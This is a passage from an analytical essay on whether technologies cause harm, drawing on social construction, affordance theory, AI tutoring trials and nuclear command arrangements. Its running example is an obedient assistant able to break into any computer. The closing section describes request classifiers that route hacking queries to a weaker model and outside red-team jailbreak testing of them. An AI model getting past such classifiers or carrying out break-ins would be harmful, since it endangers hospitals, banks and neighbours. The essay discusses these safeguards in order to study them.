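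The next step is to show interpretive flexibility, or disagreement among the groups about what the artifact was. Young men admired the Ordinary as a daring machine, while women and older men saw one that could throw them over the handlebars. The groups also gave designers different problems to solve. A racer wanted more speed, and a woman in a long skirt wanted to ride without falling off or causing a scandal. Inventors therefore produced a variety of machines, and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* notes that all of them had an equal claim to the name "bicycle".

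The disagreement ends in what Pinch and Bijker call closure. Sometimes closure is rhetorical, as when advertisements persuade people that a machine is now safe. In other cases people redefine the problem. John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Then it turned out to be fast, and according to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes, it won over important groups as a way to go faster. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted and found it difficult to imagine that the bicycle could have been designed differently.

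Pitt treats a tool as neutral, so it is the same tool whoever uses it. Pinch and Bijker argue instead that the bicycle became a single thing, which people could use well or badly, only once enough of them agreed on what it was. People might not yet have reached that kind of agreement about powerful AI. The owner of an assistant that can get in anywhere sees a secretary, but a bank might see a burglar, and a security company might see a way to find its clients' weak spots. People might hire such assistants without much fear if the security company's view prevailed, but the government might seize this one if the bank's did.

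### Robert Moses's low bridges

Supporters and critics of social construction have argued most over Winner's story of the low bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses was in charge of many of New York's parks, roads and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. In his 1980 essay, Winner claimed that Moses deliberately built some two hundred overpasses too low for buses, which made it hard for poor people and Black people, who often relied on public transport, to reach Jones Beach, the public park Moses was proudest of.

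*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, whose account relies on two interviews recorded decades after the event. Joerges points out that park authorities throughout the United States already banned buses and lorries from parkways, with apparently only one exception, near Washington, so Moses hardly needed low bridges to keep them out. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Black New Yorkers could therefore reach the beaches by other routes, yet Jones Beach remained overwhelmingly white. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", and Moses also vetoed a railway branch to the beach.

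Later measurements gave some support to Winner. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a professor of city planning at Cornell University, compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on similar roads of the period. The average clearance was 2.73 metres on the Southern State (eastbound), 3.08 metres on the Hutchinson River Parkway and 3.13 metres on the Saw Mill, according to The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, answers that a lower bridge doesn't prove a racist motive, and that such a plan would mostly have excluded working-class whites at the time. It adds that a bus company advertised daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach in the summer of 1937.

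The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper also had a bus timetable. According to a post on a mailing list of SIGCIS, a society for historians of computing, they considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Instead, they argued that no timetable could settle the matter. They compared the bridge story to an urban legend, which people retell for their own purposes, and they thought there would always be competing accounts of Moses's true intentions and the bridges' real effects.

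That goes too far, because even if we never know what Moses wanted, anyone can measure a bridge's height, and a bus that is too tall will hit it whatever the driver believes about the bridge. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges points out that people who have to decide what to do about a real bridge can rarely leave its meaning open. He still thinks that a thing's power comes less from its shape than from the rights people have over it, such as the right to use the road.

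The evidence fits that idea fairly well for the 1920s, when a rule excluded buses and the low bridges made little difference. But the state could repeal the rule quickly, and the bridges would then keep tall buses off the road for as long as they stood, even if everyone in the state government wanted to allow them. Miller makes a similar point about how long material things last, though he assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's history is true.

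### People whom the method leaves out

In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), Winner attacked social construction for its "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". Pinch and Bijker can explain why one kind of bicycle prevailed, but they say much less about how it then affected people's communities and daily lives. According to AcaWiki's summary, Winner also objected that the approach sets moral questions aside and overlooks groups that had no part in the argument over a technology.

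A technology may harm a group that nobody consulted about it. In Winner's example of the tomato harvester, the growers and engineers had much more influence over the design than the farm workers who lost their jobs. A careful sociologist would add the workers to the list of relevant groups. *The Social Construction of Technology* goes further and proposes borrowing ideas from political economy to explain how wider social structures shape the outcome. These additions to the analysis help when people know about the technology and have an opinion of it.

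Social construction doesn't account for the risk to a neighbour who has never heard of the assistant. The neighbour gives it no meaning, and so doesn't count as a relevant social group under the definition. If only the owner knows about the assistant, the only interpretation to study is the owner's, which is that it is a secretary. Yet it could empty the neighbour's bank account tonight if the owner asked. That ability doesn't depend on society agreeing about what the assistant is. Social construction is much more convincing about a capability that many people know of, because their interpretations affect whether they ban it, buy it or panic.

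### Can people forget how to do something?

In their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atom bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can write down, store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people mostly learn it by working with those who already have it.

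Designing the atomic bomb took a great deal of tacit knowledge. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If tacit knowledge matters this much, governments that stop designing weapons may lose the skill as their last experienced designers retire or die. A later government would have the textbooks but would have to work out much of the rest again.

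Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to make Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left. But it eventually succeeded. The "Nth Country Experiment" is also less encouraging. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. They produced a credible design within about three years, though they never had to build it.

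So uninvention probably means making a weapon slow and difficult, but not impossible, to recover. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on this idea, arguing that lasting disarmament would require dismantling the whole system around the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. If that is right, whether a capability exists is partly a matter of degree. A country with blueprints but no experienced engineers is much further from having a bomb than a country with both.

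This applies poorly to AI. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which developers store in computer files. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves list files among the ways people can store explicit knowledge. Developers need plenty of tacit knowledge to train the model, but a thief who copies the weights gets the finished ability without acquiring that knowledge, whereas someone who copies the plans for a bomb still has to build it.

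The thief still needs computers and people who can run the model. Old software can become hard to maintain, and Miller notes that in 2016 the American nuclear forces still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks. Chips also wear out, and only a few companies have the specialised skills to make advanced ones. But for a chip shortage to make the stolen model unusable, the world would have to stop making such chips, which it wants for many other purposes. Even then, a very capable AI could explain how to run itself on whatever hardware was left. If every AI company closed, people might gradually forget how to train better systems, but they would be much less likely to lose an assistant that somebody had already copied.

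### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a version of the institutional view to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" although both transformed society. They distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, the development of useful products, and from diffusion, the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms across the country use the tool.

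They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world around you. A model might be capable of running a power station, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument as a long causal chain between better AI and effects on society, with benefits and risks appearing when people deploy the AI. They think many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, budgets and people's permission, so the AI couldn't remove them just by improving its own design.

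Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore look for most of the protection outside intent alignment. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and careful banks may stop the fraud anyway. They call this approach resilience, and in the guide they regret not saying more clearly that it also matters for gradual, diffuse harms.

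It is too early, at the end of 2026, to judge their forecast that economic transformation will take decades, but AI has become better at paid work very quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often a client would accept the results. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

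Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with ten leading AI systems on a wider range of questions. The prediction still narrowly holds, since the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

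Adoption looks more like what they expected, since generative AI takes up only a small share of American working hours by Meng and Chen's figures. Capability scores can also overstate how well a model does real work. Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*), so some customers are adopting AI very fast. There is a gap between capability and use, but little evidence here of how long it will last.

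*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because slow adoption is evidence about today's organisations, not about what a system could do once those organisations had changed. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are more sympathetic to an institutional approach and mock writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

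Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is fairly reassuring about the unused assistant. The assistant has an enormous capability but has had almost no effect on anybody except its owner. On this view, if other people are worried, they should make hospitals and banks harder to break into. But slow adoption protects people mainly against changes that need many organisations to cooperate. A hospital may take years to buy an AI system, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, but someone who wants to shut the hospital down doesn't need its staff to adopt anything. The assistant's owner already has the computer, the connection and the password, and could turn the capability into power with a single command.

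## The view that harm depends on what a design makes easy or hard

Some writers on design and technology ask what an artifact makes easy or hard, and for whom. Their main concept is the affordance, an action that an artifact makes possible, easier or harder for a given user in a given setting. For example, the command that turns the assistant's capability into power might be a large button on the first screen, or it might take a day of typing that only a security expert could manage. The capability is the same in both cases, but a bored or angry owner is far more likely to use it if all it takes is pressing a button.

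### Chairs, postboxes and plugs

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, he defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". What an object affords depends on the animal as well as the object. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a person. A seat has to be about knee-high, so a child needs a lower one than an adult does.

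Gibson thought an affordance depends on the animal but not on what the animal wants at the moment. An earlier psychologist, Kurt Koffka, had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to send. Gibson replied that it affords letter-mailing to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal system, even when they have none to send. Similarly, the assistant affords its owner a break-in even on days when the owner only wants the calendar. People can also be wrong about what things afford, as when they walk into a glass door.

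Donald Norman, who brought the word into design in 1988, writes in *Affordances and Design* that he should have said "perceived affordance", because designers care mostly about what users think they can do. Suppose the owner has never discovered that the assistant can break into anything. It affords break-ins in Gibson's sense but not in Norman's. (Pettit's view that people must know about their power before they can dominate anyone is closer to Norman's.)

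The sociologist Ian Hutchby hoped that the concept of affordances would offer a middle way between technological determinism, on which machines shape society by their own logic, and social construction. Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, argued that an artifact's material form both enables and limits what people can do with it. One of his cases came from Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar, who treated machines rather like texts that people interpret. In a trial of a new computer, a volunteer called Ruth couldn't work out where to plug in a printer cable and thought she was being stupid, but the cable was for an earlier model. Grint and Woolgar emphasised who had the authority to interpret the machine, while Hutchby pointed out that the plug physically didn't fit the socket.

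Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2009), in *When is an Affordance?*, agree that the mismatch is part of the explanation but object to Hutchby's idea that objects possess affordances. They compare Ruth with the crew of Apollo 13, who had to fit square air filters into round sockets. Engineers on the ground devised a connection from suit hoses, cardboard, plastic bags and duct tape, which the astronauts built. Ruth was taking part in a test and didn't seem free to look for another cable. Whether a plug "fits" therefore depends on who is trying, what else is available and what the rules permit.

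This is a good reason to treat an affordance as a relation between artifact, user and setting. The artifact still matters, since the engineers needed duct tape only because the filters were square.

AI safety researchers often use "affordance" differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or permission to run code. Here the AI takes the place of the animal in Gibson's definition. That usage suits the worry that an AI will act against people, but if the AI is perfectly aligned, what it affords its operator matters more.

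### Fences and ropes

A student once asked the sociologist Jenny Davis about the difference between a wooden fence and a rope around a property. Both mark a boundary, but anyone can step over the rope. In a post on The Society Pages, Davis proposed four terms for how strongly an artifact affords something. She later expanded the list to six. According to Laddapong's interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (2021), the framework is for analyzing how technologies afford, for whom and under what circumstances.

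The terms are metaphors for degrees of pressure. "Request" and "demand" describe pressure that the artifact puts on its user. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how it responds to what the user already wants to do. "Allow" can describe either.

| Term | Everyday example | The assistant that can enter any computer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A speed bump makes fast driving uncomfortable | A message suggests reading a rival's emails before a meeting, but the owner can close it |
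| Demand | A car won't start until the driver blows into a breathalyser | The owner must record a reason before entering another computer |
| Encourage | A "Like" button makes it easy to react to a post | A curious owner finds a list of the neighbours' devices, each with an "Open" button |
| Discourage | An email service hides its "unsend" setting several menus deep | The owner has to wait a day and confirm the command twice |
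| Refuse | Some cars won't lock with the key in the ignition | A filter blocks every command aimed at a hospital |
| Allow | A bridge carries cars of any make | The owner can type in any address, without prompts or obstacles |

All six versions could run on the same AI. Davis (2022) says in *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning* that features "shape, but do not determine" what people do with a technology, so an owner might ignore the list of devices or wait out the day.

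Davis adds three conditions that vary between users. Perception is whether they know about a function. Dexterity is whether they have the physical and mental ability to use it, and someone in a wheelchair can't use the New York subway's stairs. Cultural and institutional legitimacy is whether other people and the law support the use. The law lets a licensed driver use a car, but not an equally skilful driver without a licence. Similarly, a tester hired by a hospital to attack its computers and a teenager who does it for fun may type the same words into the assistant, but the tester has a contract and the teenager is committing a crime.

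With a perfectly aligned assistant, perception and dexterity do little to hold anyone back, because owners can ask the assistant what it can do and then tell it what they want, without the skill that an ordinary hacking tool requires. Legitimacy may not restrain them either if nobody finds out what they did. The obstacles in the table are also weaker, because an owner who is tired of waiting can tell the assistant to get around the delay, and an obedient assistant will try. The delay holds only if somebody other than the owner controls it and the assistant can't break into that person's computer.

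The framework also starts from the user, and the neighbour doesn't use the assistant. Gibson noticed that by making life easier for themselves, people had made it harder for most other animals. More recently, *Ghost Framing Theory* (2026) points out that when a startup founder uses AI to write a pitch, the AI's affordances also affect the investors who judge it, and who may not know that the founder used AI. It argues that the investors ultimately benefit, but a fraudster could use the same abilities to deceive them. To find the harm in the assistant, we have to ask what it makes easy for the owner to do to the neighbour.

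### Does a thing's value depend on what its designers wanted?

Affordances also bear on the dispute over whether technology is neutral. Kroes and van de Poel (2014) hold in *Can technology embody values?* that an artifact embodies a value if somebody designed it to contribute to that value and its designed properties enable it to do so. A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people from floods and it can do so. A bread knife may contribute to health, but nobody designed it for health, so it doesn't embody that value.

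The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that we usually can't tell what designers intended. A carpenter might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and we couldn't tell which from the finished object. If designers' intentions determined a product's values, an exact copy made for a different purpose would embody different values from the original. Klenk also thinks that an artifact's values should be able to change when people adapt it to new purposes, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players. A new use can't add a value if values depend on the designers' original intentions.

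On Klenk's alternative account, an artifact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. The value is positive if we have reason to welcome the ability and negative if we have reason to oppose it. An AK-47 rifle makes killing easy, so on this account it is morally bad, whatever its designer wanted and whether or not anyone fires it.

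Klenk argues that we should grade affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. This keeps the view from condemning nearly everything. A spoon has little or no negative value, even though a determined person can kill with one. An AK-47 adrift in space still affords killing, but it plausibly loses its negative value because nobody is normally in a position to fire it there. Miller reaches a similar verdict on the gun in space.

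The assistant does badly on two of the test's three questions. Its owner would almost certainly succeed in a break-in, and could do it at home on an ordinary evening. It does better on the third question because only one person has this ability. If the developer sold a million copies, the assistant would do much worse on that question, even though each copy could do no more than before.

If the developers wanted to make a secretary and the ability to break in was an accident of training, the assistant embodies a bad value on Klenk's view but not on Kroes and van de Poel's. Kroes and van de Poel could still say the developers may have been careless. Klenk's verdict is more useful to someone deciding what to do about the assistant, because the danger to the neighbour is the same whether or not the developers intended the ability. Intentions matter more when we are deciding whom to blame, and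 Klenk accepts that they might be a second source of value.

Research on AI products has in practice been largely consistent with Klenk's view. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) call features harmful without considering the designers' intentions, partly because intentions are hard to establish.

Klenk's account has trouble, though, with things that make both good and bad actions easy. The assistant could test a hospital's defences as easily as shut the hospital down. We have reason to welcome one ability and oppose the other, so the assistant embodies both values, and Klenk gives no method for combining them.

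### When users can ask for almost anything

That difficulty is worse for general-purpose AI. A rifle has few normal uses, but people ask the same chatbot for recipes, legal advice and computer code. If the chatbot makes any task its users can describe easier, there seems to be no stable set of affordances to judge.

The design of an ordinary AI product can still be judged, because it makes some actions much easier than others. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 27 articles on AI interfaces and grouped the potentially harmful designs into four kinds: familiar online tricks, humanlike cues, misleading explanations, and interfaces so smooth that people act on impulse. In one study they describe, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their conversations out of future training had to give up their chat history or find a request form hidden in a help page. None of the participants managed to find and use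 the form. In Davis's terms, the design discouraged privacy and, for these people, practically refused it, whatever they were using ChatGPT for.

So we can judge a particular product, with its default settings and usual users, even though we can't list everything the underlying model might do. The judgement may not last, and we would then have to assess the product again, because many AI systems keep adjusting to their users, as social media feeds do. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the interface affects this adjustment, since it influences what users click.

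The "allow" version of the all-entering assistant is a harder case for this account. It does whatever the owner asks, and no request takes more effort than another. Its affordances are hardly more specific than "the owner gets what the owner wants", so we need to know about the owner to predict the harm. The account is therefore least informative about the kind of system that perfect alignment would seem to produce.

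But even perfect alignment doesn't determine every detail of a design. One aligned assistant might wait for instructions, while another suggests things its owner would probably like, such as checking a rival's prices. Both are trying to do what the owner wants, but the second is more likely to lead to a break-in the owner would never have thought of.

Klenk compares an affordance to a disposition. Someone who would panic in a lift is claustrophobic even if they have never been in one, and the assistant likewise affords break-ins before the first one happens. This explains how an unused system can be bad to have around, which Pitt denies. But it doesn't show that the unused assistant has already harmed the neighbour or anyone else, which would take a different argument, such as the republican one.

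### The man who ate a car

In 1970 an Australian strongman, Leon Sampson, ate a car to win a prize of 20,000 Australian dollars. If eating counts as one of the car's affordances, it seems that an object's affordances include whatever somebody eventually does with it. Bloomfield and colleagues use the case to argue that adding to the list of a car's affordances explains nothing, and that Sampson's behaviour makes more sense in a culture that rewards bizarre stunts. They would rather investigate how affordances come about than use them as explanations.

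The same problem could make the account of harm unfalsifiable. If an owner uses the assistant to rob a bank, we can say that the design encouraged it, and if the owner doesn't, we can say that perception, dexterity or legitimacy was missing. Davis's categories also have no sharp boundaries, so we can relabel a failed "demand" as a "request" afterwards. Norman made a similar complaint in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (1999), where he objected to designers who casually announced that they had put an affordance on a screen, with "no data, just opinion". His *Signifiers, Not Affordances* (2008) called the term "widely used and misused".

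The best reply is to say, before the outcome is known, which users will find an action easy, in which setting, and how easy. Ibrahim and colleagues, following earlier work, separate a feature (a button), its affordance (the user can see that it is for clicking) and the outcome (the user submits a form). Keeping these apart requires such a prediction, because one can't then infer the affordance from the outcome.

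Psychologists have tested a claim of this kind with stairs. In 1984 William Warren found that short and tall men judged a step too high to climb at about the same fraction of their own leg length, nearly nine-tenths. The experiment could have found different fractions for the two groups. A similarly definite claim about the assistant might be that fewer than 5 in 100 new owners will discover how to open a neighbour's phone within a month. Many claims about what technology "affords" are much vaguer, and the objection is fair when applied to them.

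### What should change, and what should stay the same

If this view is right, harm should vary with the design and the user even when the capability stays fixed. The other views don't predict this, or at least not in the same way. The strong version of Winner's claim implies that a society has to guard a dangerous technology however awkward it is to operate. Republicans would say the neighbour is still in the owner's power even if a break-in takes a day instead of a second, as long as nobody can stop it. Social constructionists expect the effects to depend on what groups think of the assistant, so they have less reason to expect a difference between two designs that everybody regards the same way. Pitt could accept the prediction, since people behave differently with different tools, but would still put all the blame on the user.

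Researchers can test the prediction by changing the interface while leaving the model alone, and the likely result depends on who the users are. In an invented example, the assistant has 1,000 owners, of whom 10 are determined to break into somebody's computer and 200 are merely curious. If the assistant shows an "Open" button next to each neighbour's name, all the determined owners and a fifth of the curious ones break in, for a total of 50. If a break-in takes a day's wait and two confirmations, perhaps only one in a hundred of the curious owners bothers, and the total falls to 12. The second design prevents more than three-quarters of the break-ins but stops none of the determined owners. That is a big improvement if the harm is snooping, but almost none if one break-in could shut down every hospital in the country.

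## Can the harm be removed while the capability stays?

If a harm disappears when the design or the institutions around a capability change but the capability stays the same, the capability alone did not cause the harm. Giving the same assistant two different interfaces is one way to test this.

Medicine bottles are a simple example. Since the 1970s, American law has required many medicines to come in bottles that small children find hard to open. The tablets are as poisonous as before, but far fewer children die from swallowing them. The deaths depended on both a poisonous tablet and a bottle that was easy to open, so changing the bottle prevented many of them even though the poison was also a cause.

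A single arrangement that removes the harm and keeps the capability shows that the harm is avoidable, but one failed arrangement doesn't show that it is unavoidable. Safeguards can also cause harm. People with arthritis struggle to open child-resistant medicine caps, and the worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes would prevent bombings by ending everybody's privacy. It also matters whether anyone can later remove the safeguard.

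### One model, two tutors

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best experiment of this kind on AI, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

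Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had just their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's model GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included a correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
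|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor with safeguards | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but students who had used it did 17 per cent worse in the exam than those who had used only books. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no detectable difference to exam scores, though the margin of error allows for anything from a loss of about 9 per cent to a gain of about 7. Students misjudged these effects. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

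So the same model harmed learning in one design and did no clear harm in the other. The tutor both withheld answers and had the correct ones, so the trial can't show which safeguard made the difference. The plain chatbot was correct only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?", so it might have taught students incorrect maths. But students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where the chatbot most often reasoned wrongly. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the harm came mainly from students using it as a crutch.

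Either explanation counts against blaming the model's ability for the harm. The tutor was given the solutions, so it was if anything the more capable of the two, yet it did less harm.

The plain chatbot was arguably more obedient to the students, since many of them asked for answers and it supplied them. The tutor put the teachers' wishes first. Perfect intent alignment would not settle which design to use, because a student may want both to finish the exercise tonight and to pass the exam on Friday.

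A laboratory experiment in Berlin casts doubt on the idea that AI tutors need more restrictions. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) describes how 334 university students spent 25 minutes studying an economics text for a test. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had to read alone for the first ten minutes, and some had only the text. The researchers expected the enforced reading to help, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. Chance could explain a gap of that size (p = 0.066). This comparison is cleaner than the Turkish one because only the timing of access changed. Design seems to matter in both experiments, but "more guardrails" is too simple a rule for what works.

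### Why the 2026 trials don't settle it

Several larger trials of AI tutors were reported in 2026, with very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers the classes of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues) describes AI tools that instructors built for their own courses with the researchers' help.

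The table gives the results in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | What the students had | What the comparison group had | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of their maths lessons, in pairs, led by a teacher | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers | Ordinary remedial maths, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 |
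| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | An optional assistant that by default answered directly | The same courses without it | −0.37 (final grades) |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Tools that their own instructors had designed | Similar courses that got their tools a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 (exams without AI) |

These trials can't isolate the effect of an AI's design, because each compared AI with no AI rather than two designs of the same model. The students also differed in age, country and subject, and the researchers measured learning in different ways. Those differences might explain why guided tutors seemed to help and AI that gave answers seemed to do damage, a pattern that resembles the Turkish trial's.

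Use also varied widely. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of the students spent at least the intended 12 hours with Gemini. In Tennessee, almost everyone tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the exercises may account for most of the gains. In Sierra Leone, the AI's capability also changed, because Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

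The Maryland result is the strangest because only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the assistant, as Bartanen (2026) stresses in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole loss fell on them, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom of the class, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the assistant changed how instructors taught or how classmates behaved, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 instructors. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held back the wider release. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, so the trial provides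 almost no evidence about that design.

Li and colleagues studied the widest variety of AI tools, with instructors producing 33 types, from role-playing exercises to exam coaches, but they say their trial was too small to tell which types worked better. Their result does refute the claim that AI in a course damages learning whatever the design. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of how students use the AI. Results on a delayed test were most encouraging when the AI was part of a routine of practising towards mastery, though these gains were only marginally significant.

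### Who can launch a nuclear missile?

Winner's strongest example of a technology that requires a particular kind of politics is the atom bomb, which he said needs a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command whoever owns it. The nuclear states have organised their commands differently enough that comparing them can help assess this claim.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where he feared that an ally or a rogue officer might use one without permission. A locked weapon won't arm until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. The US Navy didn't put an equivalent on its missile submarines until the late 1990s, because a captain who couldn't receive the code during a war couldn't fire.

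Britain has never put code locks on its missile submarines, so the crew can launch without a code from London, though several of them must cooperate. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the submarine commanders, who are to open it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government. The letters are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander. The Royal Air Force had looser controls. According to a BBC investigation in 2007, it used a key like the one for a bicycle lock to arm its last nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998.

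American and British submarines carry the same missile, the Trident II, from a shared stock, but only the American crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch it. The warheads and the number of boats differ, but this is about as close as any historical case comes to holding the capability fixed.

Presidents have also delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised certain senior commanders to use them if an attack left no time to reach him. India, by contrast, reportedly kept its warheads disassembled for many years, with civilian scientists holding the nuclear cores and the armed forces holding the missiles, so no single organisation could have launched a nuclear weapon quickly.

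The political scientist Peter Feaver explains this variety with the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never otherwise. Code locks make unauthorised use less likely, but they also make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the people who know the codes. If a few missiles could destroy a small country's government, that country has more reason to trust its captains to launch without codes.

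Winner seems right that the bomb requires some hierarchy. Every nuclear state limits the weapons to a small, vetted group, guards them closely and expects that group to obey orders. But the degree of centralisation has varied a great deal, which counts against his word "rigidly". The bomb also doesn't require one person to have the final word. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, but that is a matter of law and custom. In 2016 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, proposed forbidding the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress has not passed the bill, but the technology doesn't rule out such a law.

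Even the common core is weaker evidence than it looks, because the armed forces that took charge of the bomb had been hierarchical since long before 1945. If a very different organisation had taken charge, we might know whether a flatter arrangement could keep the weapons safe, but trying one now would be risky.

### The same model for different customers

A software company can change who may use a capability much more easily than a navy can. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of organisations that defend important computer systems. The group later grew to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

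In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the restricted group. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. When Anthropic tested Fable on offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers blocking such requests outright, it made no progress, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers.

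Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks, and hopes to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

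This is close to an ideal version of the test, because the same weights are dangerous when some people use them and much less dangerous when others do. But for a hospital that fears a break-in, the capability to break in still exists, and several hundred organisations can use it.

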